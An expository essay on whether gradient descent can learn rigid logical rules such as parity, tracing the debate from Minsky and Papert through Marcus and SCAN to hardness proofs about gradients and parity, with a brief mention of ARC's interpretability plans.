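# Can gradient descent find rigid, logical explanations? The objection and the evidence from language models

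## The objection and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers usually start with random weights and use a procedure called gradient descent to adjust them, a little at a time, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Language models and most other large AI systems get their abilities from this procedure or close variants of it. A long-standing objection is that gradient descent misses logical rules, because it makes small changes to continuous numbers, while a logical rule seems to be either right or wrong, with no partly right versions for small steps to improve.

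The objection matters for what networks can learn. It also matters for a newer hope, held by some researchers, of using gradient descent to find explanations of what trained networks do. If a network reasons, an explanation of it may have to contain logical rules, which gradient descent may be unable to find.

### Gradient descent in brief

A network's parameter space is the set of all possible settings of its weights. A network with a million weights has a parameter space of a million dimensions, and each point in it is one setting. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does at a given point. A common choice is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the network's output and the right answer, averaged over the examples.

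The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the gradient and η is a small number that sets the step size. If there is a single weight and the loss is (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so with η = 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the weight moves to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

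The calculation uses only the slope at the current point, so if a much better setting lies across flat ground, the gradient does not point towards it.

### The premises

In *Modular Learning and Reasoning on ARC*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, the speaker raised the worry that "it is difficult to learn solid rules with the gradient descent". ARC here is a collection of visual puzzles, not the research organisation discussed below. The speaker's example was telling whether a point lies inside or outside a shape. One exact method is to draw a straight line outwards from the point and count how often it crosses the boundary. An odd count means inside and an even count means outside, so miscounting a single crossing reverses the answer.

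Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. An explanation of how something reasons consists of exact rules.
2. Close variants of an exact rule fail. Change one symbol and the result is not a slightly worse rule but a useless one.
3. Gradient descent needs close variants of its target to be partly right, because only then does the loss fall on the way there.
4. Therefore gradient descent cannot arrive at an explanation of how something reasons.

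A rule is rigid if its close variants fail about as badly as unrelated rules do. Proponents of the objection accept that gradient descent finds other things very well, and the objection's force comes from the contrast between those things and rigid rules.

### A target with a slope: the feature direction

When a network processes an input, each of its neurons produces a number. These numbers, called activations, define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature direction is a direction in that space that stands for one property of the input. The further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the network registers the property. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, describes a network that predicts what a camera will show. One of its neurons might register whether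 a person is standing in front of the camera. If the network represents this along a direction instead, explaining its predictions means finding that direction.

Suppose the activations vary equally in all directions. If someone guesses the direction and is off by an angle θ, the reading along the guessed direction accounts for a fraction cos²θ of the variation in the property.

| Angle between guess and truth | Share of the signal kept |
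|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 10° | 97% |
| 45° | 50% |
| 80° | 3% |
| 90° | 0% |

If the loss is the lost share of the signal, 1 − cos²θ, its slope with respect to the angle is sin 2θ. This is positive everywhere between 0° and 90°, so turning the guess slightly towards the true direction always reduces the loss. Gradient descent can therefore start from a random guess. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction keeps on average a thousandth of the signal, which corresponds to an angle of about 88°. The slope there is only about 0.06, but it grows as the guess turns towards the true direction, reaching its maximum of 1 at 45°. Labelled examples of the property are enough to compute the loss without knowing the true direction in advance.

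### A target without one: parity and inference

Parity is the rule that tells whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) uses the standard mathematical form, in which each bit is +1 or −1 and the parity over a chosen set S is the product of the bits in S. The table below uses zeros and ones, and compares the parity of three bits with the parity of the first two.

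| x₁ x₂ x₃ | Parity of all three | Parity of x₁ and x₂ | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The two rules agree on four of the eight inputs, which is no better than guessing. Finding two of the three relevant bits therefore gives the same score as finding none.

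This holds for any number of bits. Multiplying two different parities in the +1/−1 form cancels every bit that belongs to both sets and leaves the parity of the bits that belong to only one. That parity is +1 on exactly half of all inputs, so the two original parities agree exactly half the time. With 20 input bits, there are 1,048,576 possible sets. One scores 100% and all the others score 50%, so comparing the scores of wrong candidates doesn't help find the right one.

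Rules of inference can behave the same way. Logicians write P→Q for "if P then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. The rule "from P and P→Q infer Q" is valid, but swapping the first P with the last Q gives the invalid rule "from Q and P→Q infer P".

| P | Q | P→Q | From P and P→Q infer Q | From Q and P→Q infer P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | applies, conclusion true | applies, conclusion true |
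| true | false | false | does not apply | does not apply |
| false | true | true | does not apply | applies, conclusion false |
| false | false | true | does not apply | does not apply |

A rule applies in the rows where both of its premises are true. The valid rule applies in one row, and its conclusion is true there. The swapped rule applies in two rows, and its conclusion is false in one of them. Its second premise, P→Q, adds nothing because it is true whenever Q is true, so the rule amounts to "from Q infer P". If all rows are equally likely, that is right half the time. In a chain of ten such steps, each independently right half the time, all ten are right about once in a thousand attempts.

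Some exact rules are not rigid. The majority of three bits, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1, is as exact a rule as parity. Yet copying the first bit gives the right answer on six of the eight possible inputs, and using the other two bits as well can improve on that. So the premise that close variants fail holds for only some exact rules. The objection takes for granted how much of ordinary reasoning resembles parity and how much resembles majority, but this is an empirical question.

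### Neighbouring rules are not neighbouring parameters

The argument has a gap even for a rule as rigid as parity. Its premise about variants concerns rules that differ by a symbol or an input, but gradient descent moves among settings of the weights, and two settings are close when their values are close. The objection must therefore also assume that the network has to pass through the rule's failed variants to reach a setting that computes the rule, and that doing so doesn't reduce the loss.

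A very small network shows how that assumption can break down. Let r(z) be a unit that outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this a ReLU, and it is among the commonest building blocks of neural networks. Take three such units and combine them like this:

output = r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2), where s = x₁ + x₂ + w·x₃

For s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the output is 0, 1, 0 and 1. When w = 1, s is the number of ones, so the network computes the parity of all three bits exactly. When w = 0, it ignores the third bit and computes the parity of the first two.

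As w increases from 0 to 1 with everything else fixed, the output stays correct when x₃ is 0. When x₃ is 1, the output misses the correct answer by exactly 1 − w, whatever the other two bits are. The mean squared error is therefore ½(1 − w)², which strictly decreases from 0.5 at w = 0 to 0.125 at w = 0.5 and zero at w = 1. A smooth downhill path in parameter space thus connects the rules at w = 0 and w = 1, even though the two rules agree no more often than chance.

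The path exists because parameter space, unlike a list of rules, is full of blends between rules. At w = 0.5, for example, the network outputs one half for every input in which x₃ is 1, which no rule about odd and even numbers does. Researchers also construct blends on purpose. A relaxation is a continuous stand-in for a discrete choice, built so that gradients can be computed. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a search of this kind over mixtures of program symbols. A setting called the temperature starts high to keep the mixtures smooth, then falls to sharpen them towards definite symbols.

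A range of different weights can also implement the same exact rule. *Complexity Matters* (2024) contains a lemma about networks that compute the parity of k bits with k + 1 ReLU units. Each weight leading into those units has an ideal value of 1, but it can be off by up to 1/(2k), and the network can still compute the parity exactly if the output weights are adjusted to match. For five bits, any incoming weights between 0.9 and 1.1 will work.

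Settings that are far apart can also compute the same thing. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with all their connections, gives a different point in parameter space with identical behaviour. So the setting a person would write down is not the only one that works. For example, *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) gives a formula for weights that carry out a set of if-then rules exactly. In its experiments, training the same kind of model by gradient descent on synthetic rule sets produced weights far from those in the formula. Their pattern suggested that training had spread the rules across many weights instead of giving each rule its own column.

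None of this shows that gradient descent finds parity from a random start, because every weight except the sliding one was already correct. If the other weights can move too, training can also lower the loss without learning parity, by shrinking every output towards one half. A network that always outputs one half has an error of 0.25, which is lower than the 0.5 at w = 0.

A downhill path may also be too shallow to be useful. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified class of models that can compute parity. They proved that if some parameter setting fits the target perfectly, a path on which the loss never rises leads from every imperfect setting to a better one. But around one half-learned state of parity, the loss surface becomes flatter as the number of bits grows.

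Experiments with programs also give the objection some support. In *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026), gradient descent fitted the numerical constants of programs whose structure was already fixed, and it converged in every run. The paper compares this with a 2016 result in which gradient descent had to choose the instructions themselves through a relaxation, and converged in about 2% of random restarts. Turning a discrete choice into a continuous one gives gradient descent a slope to follow, but doesn't guarantee that the slope leads to a good solution.

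The objection as stated above is therefore not a proof. Its third premise should be about nearby weights, and whether these are partly right depends on the network, the loss and the starting point as well as the rule.

### Represent, reach, generalise

Disputes about networks and logic often run together three questions that can have different answers.

A network can **represent** a rule if some choice of weights makes it compute that rule. The three-unit network does this for three-bit parity, and Furman and colleagues note that standard networks can compute parity at a size that grows only in proportion to the number of bits. *Differentiable Horn Programs* proves that suitable weights exist for its if-then rules, but states that it does not establish that gradient descent converges to them.

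**Reach** is whether a particular kind of training, from a particular starting point, arrives at such weights in a reasonable number of steps. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) attributes the trouble with parity to the use of gradients, not to limits on what networks can compute. When the target is one of many unrelated functions, the gradient hardly depends on which one it is. Yet *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently with small enough batches and a carefully designed starting point that contains no information about which parity is the target. So "cannot" in the objection's conclusion is too strong even for parity, its usual example, although the designed starting point is very different from the random ones that engineers normally use.

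A system **generalises** if what it learned in training holds on new kinds of input. DeepMind (2018) illustrated this with pictures of digits and the relation "less than". The training data include the pairs 4 < 5 and 5 < 6, but never 4 < 6. A system that handles new handwriting in the familiar pairs has generalised visually. To get 4 < 6 right, it must have learned something closer to the rule itself.

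A network can reach a low training loss and still fail to generalise. Suppose the target is the parity of three bits, but the third bit is 0 in every training example. A network that computes the parity of the first two bits then fits the data perfectly. Its loss and gradient are zero, so training stops changing the network, even though it is wrong on every input where the third bit is 1. A shortcut is a statistical cue that gives right answers on the training data without following the rule. Here the shortcut is the parity of the first two bits, which works only while the third bit is 0. The CBMM talk gives a more familiar example, in which an image-captioning system that had never seen a baby with a toothbrush offered "a boy holding a baseball bat" among its guesses.

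The examples fit both the right rule and the wrong one, which ignores the third bit. Any method learning from those examples alone would have faced the same ambiguity, so the network's failure to use the third bit does not show a limit of gradient descent.

### A network that reasons, and an explanation of that network

The word "find" in the objection also covers two searches. One is for a network that gives right answers, and the other is for an explanation of why an existing network behaves as it does.

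The parity network above illustrates the difference. The network is a handful of numbers. An explanation of it might be that the first stage counts the ones and the second turns the count into 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, so the network is always right. This explanation saves little effort for three bits, since anyone can check all eight inputs, but it would still establish the result for a hundred bits, where nobody could check every input.

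The search for a network and the search for an explanation have different spaces and different losses. The first searches over settings of the weights, and its loss counts wrong answers. The second searches over candidate explanations, written in a form that permits small changes, and its loss has to measure how well a candidate accounts for the network's behaviour. A slope in one space does not imply a slope in the other. Training might pass through useful blends to reach a network that computes a rigid rule, even if there are no useful blends among the explanations of that network.

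ARC's plan depends on the second search. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent while the network trains, and in the current version of the plan, it tries to detect structure as training adds it to the weights. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, gave less than even odds that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it.

The premise that explanations consist of exact rules applies differently to the two searches. ARC does not require an explanation that a person could read. In its post, ARC considers explanations with as many as 175 billion numbers, which is the number of weights in the language model GPT-3. An explanation that large could include exact rules, approximate regularities and feature directions. How much of it has to be rigid depends on what the network learned in training. If the network answers logic problems using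 many overlapping shortcuts rather than an exact rule, a correct explanation will describe the shortcuts.

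## 1969 to 2023: the dispute over whether networks can learn rules

Arguments that networks cannot learn rules are much older than language models, and they have made different claims. The earliest was a theorem about what a network could compute with any choice of weights. Later arguments were about which solutions training finds and whether those solutions work on new inputs.

### *Perceptrons* and parity

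*Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, analysed an early kind of network called the perceptron. A perceptron applies yes-or-no tests to its input, multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. Each test may read only some of the input bits. The book's main result on parity, as the course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* state it, is that a perceptron can compute the parity of n bits only if at least one test reads all n.

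To prove this, suppose every test misses at least one bit. For any one test, the inputs can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the same missed bit. One has an odd number of ones and the other an even number, but the test gives the same result for both. Each test, whatever its weight, therefore adds as much to the totals of the odd inputs overall as to those of the even inputs, so the two sets of totals have the same sum. But a perceptron that computes parity must give every odd input a total above the threshold and every even input a total at or below it. Since there are equally many odd and even inputs, the two sums cannot be equal.

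With two bits, parity is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. If each test reads a single bit, the totals are w₁ and w₂ for the two odd inputs, and 0 and w₁ + w₂ for the two even inputs. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂, so no threshold separates the odd totals from the even ones.

This proof concerns only what a perceptron can represent, not how it is trained. According to an online comment under Minsky's name, almost the whole book is about whether suitable weights exist, so no training method could refute its theorems.

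A network can overcome the limit with a hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output. *Learning Internal Representations*, a 1986 book chapter by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, describes the case of two bits. If a third input is 1 only when both bits are 1, the network can compute XOR with weights of 1, 1 and −2, which give totals of 0 for the even inputs and 1 for the odd ones. A hidden unit that reads both bits can supply this third value. For n bits, one hidden unit can switch on when there is at least one 1, the next when there are at least two, and so on, with output weights that alternate between +1 and −1. Each of these units reads every bit, as the theorem requires.

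Minsky and Papert knew this, as the chapter acknowledges. Many readers still took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert later objected in *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert website, that the book had proved much less.

### Training a hidden layer

Researchers knew that networks with hidden layers could compute XOR, but, as *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) recounts, they did not know how to train them. Training examples specify the right output, but not what the hidden units should do. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularised a solution called back-propagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed. This gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight. The method needs units with a smooth response because a hard threshold is flat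 on both sides of its jump. The smooth unit is therefore a relaxation of a yes-or-no decision.

Gradient descent nearly always worked on XOR. According to *XOR*, an online guide to the experiment, a small network took about 558 passes through the four examples, and only about two of several hundred runs got stuck in a local minimum. A local minimum is a point where every small step raises the loss, although better settings exist elsewhere. The 1986 chapter also describes parity networks for up to eight bits. Through training alone, their hidden units came to count the ones in the input, much like the hand-built solution above.

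Rumelhart and colleagues reported that they had rarely encountered poor local minima, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They suggested that adding connections adds dimensions to parameter space, which provide ways around the barriers that create these minima. This was an early answer to the objection's third premise, though it was based on experience rather than proof.

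The experiments showed that gradient descent can reach a rigid rule when the input has few bits. They showed little about generalisation, because the training set for XOR contained all four possible inputs. Minsky's comment also points to the danger of getting stuck, and the later hardness proofs for parity concern much larger numbers of bits.

### Systematicity, and rules as approximate descriptions

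In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a different argument. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this property of thought systematicity: the ability to have one thought brings with it the ability to have others with related content. ("Connectionism" was the usual name for research on the mind using neural networks.)

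If thoughts are built from symbols, we should expect systematicity. A mind that can think "John loves Mary" should also be able to think "Mary loves John", because both thoughts are made from the same parts, combined in the same way. A network could instead have a separate unit for each thought, so it could have either one without the other. A network might still be systematic, but the fact that it is a network would not explain why.

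Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, as a computer chip can, so they did not deny that networks can represent rules. Their question, why mastering some cases should bring mastery of related ones, is the closest of the three to generalisation. As *Systematicity redux* describes their challenge, a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, in which case it offers no alternative to one.

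That dilemma is a problem for someone who wants to replace symbols in psychology, but much less of a problem for the view that gradient descent can find rules. If training produced a network that implemented a symbolic system, Fodor and Pylyshyn could cite the network as support for their theory of mind, but it would also be evidence that gradient descent can find rules.

The main rival account came out in the same year. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposed that a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and that symbolic rules describe the result at a higher level. The rules may capture the system's competence, meaning what it does under ideal conditions, while its actual behaviour departs from them in places.

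For example, suppose a single smooth unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 0.5))), where x is 0 or 1 and k is a weight. At k = 2, the output is 0.27 or 0.73, a weak preference. At k = 20, it is 0.00005 or 0.99995, and "copy the input" describes the unit very well. That description becomes gradually more accurate as k increases, with no step at which the preference turns into a rule.

If this is right, it undermines the objection's first premise, because an exact explanation of a network that reasons would describe the constraints, and rules would summarize their effect. But Smolensky offered this as a hypothesis, and he thought it far from clear that connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

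Chater and Oaksford (1990) disputed the premise in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replying that connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations into networks. Several more models followed, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Settling the dispute required a test that a network could clearly pass or fail.

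### Marcus and the identity function

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the psychologist Gary Marcus tested whether a network could learn one of the simplest possible rules, copying its input. The network had ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, and he trained it to reproduce strings of ten binary digits. It mastered the task when he trained it on all 1,024 strings. But when he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and then gave it ten ones, it returned nine ones and a zero. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers did not help.

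Marcus informally showed people a smaller version, and they consistently copied the last digit as well as the others. The rules "copy nine digits and then write 0" and "copy all ten" fit every training example equally well, so he did not call the network's answer an error in any absolute sense. The same ambiguity arose in the parity example where the third bit was always 0. Marcus was interested in the difference between how people and the network resolved it.

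He traced the network's choice to the way back-propagation changes a weight:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

The tenth input was 0 throughout training, so the last factor was 0 and the weights leading out of that input never changed. The weights leading into the tenth output did change, but their error signal depended only on the tenth digit. Nothing the other nine outputs learned about copying transferred to the tenth. More examples of the same kind would not fix this. In a related test on sentences of the form "a rose is a rose", Marcus argued that a network could train on 999 words and still fail on the thousandth.

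Marcus described his argument as being about learning, and Minsky and Papert's as being about representation, since his networks could represent the identity function. In the terms used here, his argument is about generalisation, because the network fit its training data well but learned a different rule from the one people prefer.

The result depends very much on how the network is built. Suppose all ten positions share one weight w, so that each output is w times its input. On even numbers, the squared error is proportional to (w − 1)², so gradient descent leads straight to w = 1. The network then copies the last digit correctly, although it never saw a 1 there in training. Marcus considered a similar design, in which a single input and output move along the string. He agreed that it would work, but said that it implements a symbolic procedure: for each digit, copy it. This defends his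 thesis about the mind but limits the objection, because it means gradient descent can find a rule that extends to unseen values if the engineer chooses a suitable structure. To do so, the engineer has to know in advance that the network should treat the positions alike.

### SCAN

By the 2010s, networks could translate sentences they had never seen, which suggested that they generalised well. But they needed very large training sets, so they might not have been combining familiar words by rule. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether networks could do this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands and the actions they stand for. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. A learner that has worked out what "twice" does to "walk" and "run" should be able to apply it to "jump".

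They tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and trained each on 100,000 presentations. Accuracy on unseen commands depended on how they split the commands between training and testing.

| What the test commands require | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% |
| Combining "turn left" with other words, after seeing the command only alone | 90.3% |
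| Combining "jump" with other words, after seeing it only alone | 1.2% |

The best networks in every test got at least 95% of their training commands right, so they had fitted the data, but they had not learned a rule that applied to every verb. They did much better on "turn left" than on "jump" because the action for "turn left" also appears in the answers to other training commands, such as "walk left". Even in the "turn left" test, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left".

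A reasonable defence is that nothing in the training data showed that "jump" behaves like "walk". Lake and Baroni tested this by adding some combined "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that treated verbs as interchangeable would not need dozens of examples, but the steady improvement also doesn't fit the view that a network has either learned a rule or learned nothing.

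Follow-up work found the failure less severe but still present. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reported some generalisation from better-tuned models. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used new combinations of familiar words and still confirmed the original conclusion. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a study of convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a sequence. These networks generalised better than recurrent ones, but the pattern of their errors suggested that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

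### The same architecture with different training

Almost six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni changed the training and got a very different result. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they used a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with no added symbolic machinery. They replaced the fixed set of examples with a stream of small tasks called episodes, each containing some worked examples and a new command. For SCAN, they shuffled word meanings between episodes, so a word could mean one action in one episode and another in the next.

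In ordinary training, a network can lower its loss by memorising what each word means in the contexts where it appears. Memorising does not help when the meanings are shuffled, so the network can lower its loss only by working out the meanings from the worked examples and combining them, which is the skill SCAN tests.

| Test | Error, ordinary training | Error, training on episodes |
|---|---|---|
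| "Jump" in new combinations | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| "Around right" in new combinations | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| "Opposite right" in new combinations | 100% | 0.06% |

The researchers also tested the transformer alongside 25 people, who saw 14 examples in an invented language and then interpreted 10 new instructions. People gave the answer that follows from the rules 80.7% of the time. The best trained network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers at random according to its probabilities, and every time when they took its top choice. The 82.4% is close to the human figure partly because the training answers included human-like mistakes at about the human rate. The perfect score is stronger evidence that networks can learn rules, because the grammar in the test had not appeared in training.

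The network trained on episodes failed every time on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its commands are new, but does not by itself extend to unfamiliar kinds of episode. The network had learned to use new words systematically, but not to apply rules to sequences of any length.

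### What was settled by 2023

It was largely settled that networks can represent rules. A network with a hidden layer can compute parity, Marcus trained one to copy every ten-digit string, and recurrent networks interpreted nearly every SCAN command after training on a random 80% of them. The psychologists Holyoak and Hummel had objected that a network like Marcus's represents copying only for a finite set of inputs, but, as Marcus replied, the same is true of any finite computer. Poor generalisation on these tests also did not reflect a fixed limit of gradient descent, since the same architecture went from almost complete failure on "jump" to almost complete success when the training changed. Defenders of the objection could still point to failures on longer sequences, and could note that Lake and Baroni had designed their training episodes around the skill they wanted the network to learn.

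It remained an open question whether ordinary training on large amounts of text would produce the same skill. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, suggested that systematicity was still difficult for it, or at least unproven.

The 2023 comparison also did not help settle the dispute between Fodor and Pylyshyn on one side and Smolensky on the other. It measured the transformer's behavior, and a network can give perfectly systematic answers whether it contains something like symbolic rules or many soft constraints that happen to agree. Telling these apart requires looking inside the network.

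## 1993 to 2026: what is proved about gradient descent and parity

Marcus's experiment and SCAN tested particular networks, so a critic could answer any failure by proposing a better design. Theorems about parity are harder to answer this way, because some of them hold for every network architecture. They prove a version of the objection, but only under assumptions that limit where it applies.

### Learning from averages

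In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model of learning. A learner in this model can ask only for approximate averages over all inputs, such as how often the answer is 1 when the third bit is 1, and never sees an individual example. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) defines a query as any function of an input x and its label y with values between −1 and 1. The reply can be any number within a tolerance τ of the function's true average.

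Gradient descent resembles a statistical query learner. The loss is an average over examples, so its gradient is also an average, and computers calculate that gradient with limited precision. If gradient descent averages over all inputs and its gradients contain such rounding errors, it fails on any problem that every statistical query learner fails on.

Suppose the target y is the parity of an unknown subset of the n bits of x, written as +1 or −1, and all inputs are equally likely. Because y takes only two values, any query is the sum of a part that depends only on x and a part of the form g(x)·y. The first part has the same average whatever the target is, so the learner can get information about the target only from the average of g(x)·y, which is the correlation between g and the target.

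No function g correlates strongly with many parities. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their correlation is zero and they behave like perpendicular axes. The squares of g's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities therefore add up to the average of g², which is at most 1. For example, the majority of three bits has a correlation of ½ with each single bit, −½ with the parity of all three, and 0 with the other four parities. The squares of the four nonzero correlations are each ¼, so they add up to 1.

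Therefore, at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with g above τ. For the others, 0 is an acceptable reply, so the learner can't tell them apart. With 50 bits there are 2⁵⁰ parities, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. If τ is 0.001, each query rules out at most a million of them, and the learner may need about a billion queries. With 100 bits it may need about 10²⁴.

Individual examples contain much more information than these averages. With the bits written as zeros and ones again, we can define s₁ as 1 if the first bit belongs to the unknown set and 0 if it does not, and define s₂, s₃ and so on in the same way for the other bits. If the inputs 110, 011 and 001 all have the label 1, then s₁ + s₂, s₂ + s₃ and s₃ are all odd. So s₃ is 1, s₂ is 0 and s₁ is 1, and the target is the parity of the first and third bits. This method is called Gaussian elimination. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness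 of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

Gaussian elimination works because parity is a set of linear equations, but a few wrong labels are enough to make it fail. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis*, a 2025 paper, reports that no known algorithm learns a noisy parity of k out of n bits in time n^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. So when the labels are noisy, the difficulty is not limited to gradient descent.

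### How much the gradient reveals

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* applies the same reasoning to the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output at some setting of the weights, let h(x) be the target, and let the loss be the average of ½(p(x) − h(x))². Deriving the bound then takes five steps.

1. The slope of the loss for the i-th weight is the average of (p(x) − h(x))·gᵢ(x), where gᵢ(x) is the rate at which the output changes as that weight rises.
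2. This equals the average of p(x)·gᵢ(x) minus the average of h(x)·gᵢ(x). Only the second average depends on the target.
3. Suppose the target is one of N functions that are uncorrelated with each other, each with an average square of at most 1. The squares of gᵢ's correlations with all N functions then add up to at most the average of gᵢ², as they did for majority.
4. If each of the N functions is equally likely to be the target, the expected square of the part that depends on the target is therefore at most the average of gᵢ² divided by N.
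5. Adding this up over all the weights gives the bound:

variance of the gradient ≤ G²/N

The variance is the average squared distance between the gradient for one target and the mean gradient over all N targets. G² is an upper limit on the average of g₁² + g₂² + …, so G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights.

Taking the square root of the variance bound shows that the signal's typical size is at most G/√N. For parities of 50 bits, that is about one part in 34 million of G. Random sampling adds error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so an engineer would need something like 2⁵⁰ examples to bring the error down to the size of the signal. A deeper or wider network doesn't avoid the bound, since the architecture affects it only through G.

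The paper also reports an experiment in which a network with one hidden layer was trained on the parity of a random subset of its d input bits. The network was large enough to represent any such parity, but its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing. At that size, the bound limits the signal to about one part in 33,000.

The bound describes the gradient at one fixed point. It does not by itself prove that a whole training run fails, because small signals might add up over many steps. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* makes this point and proves failure for a version of gradient descent that averages over all inputs and adds a little random noise to the weights at each step. For large enough n, no network of reasonable size trained this way learns a random parity in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, whatever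 its starting weights. Even noise with a variance of 2^(−n/10) is enough to hide the signal.

For 500 bits, 2^(n/10) is about 10¹⁵ steps, but for 50 bits it is only 32. The theorem therefore shows how fast the difficulty grows but doesn't explain why parity is already hard for real networks to learn at 30 bits.

### When the target is known in advance

These proofs rely on the learner not knowing which parity is the target. There is only one parity of all n bits, so a statistical query learner could output it without making any queries. Yet networks trained in the usual way also have trouble learning this parity.

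Shoshani and Shamir proved a theorem that covers this case. It applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian (bell-curve) starting weights, trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations. For any fixed parity of k bits, the correlation between the network's output and the parity stays below e^(−k/18) with high probability, unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in k. A perfect network would have a correlation of 1. The constants are again loose, and with ordinary settings the theorem applies only to parities of roughly a thousand bits or more.

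Training fails because the gradient for each hidden unit depends on how well a weighted vote of the input bits correlates with the parity, and Shoshani and Shamir show that this correlation is exponentially small for nearly all randomly weighted votes. The random perturbations then outweigh the gradient, and training becomes close to a random walk. A vote that weights all the bits equally is an exception, because its correlation with the parity of all n bits can be as large as about 1/√n.

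The number of steps needed to learn parity can depend heavily on the starting weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* proves that a two-layer network can learn the parity of all n bits in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, if every weight into the hidden layer starts at +1 or −1. With Gaussian starting weights and everything else the same, the network needs exponentially many steps.

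The +1/−1 start works because every term in a hidden unit's weighted sum is then +1 or −1, so the sum determines how many terms are −1. If that number is even, the product of the terms is +1, and otherwise it is −1. This product equals the parity of the input, except for a sign that depends only on the weights. Each unit's sum therefore determines the parity before training begins, and training only has to learn how to compute the parity from the sums. For one type of unit, about n² hidden units and a single gradient step are enough. With unequal Gaussian weights, the sum no longer gives the count in this way, although the proof still works if the random variation around ±1 is no larger than about 1/n.

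A flat loss surface may also slow training. Near the half-learned state that Furman and colleagues studied for n-bit parity, moving the weights a distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 64 bits and r = 0.1, that is a constant times 10⁻³³, so gradient descent would barely move there. Furman and colleagues did not prove that training usually passes near this state, so flatness is a plausible but not established cause of slow learning.

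### Parity of a few bits

The variance bound allows a much larger signal when the target parity involves only a few of the bits, even though such a parity is just as rigid as a longer one. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, and the square root of 19,600 is 140. The bound therefore allows a signal as large as 1/140 of G, compared with one part in 34 million when the target could be any parity of the 50 bits.

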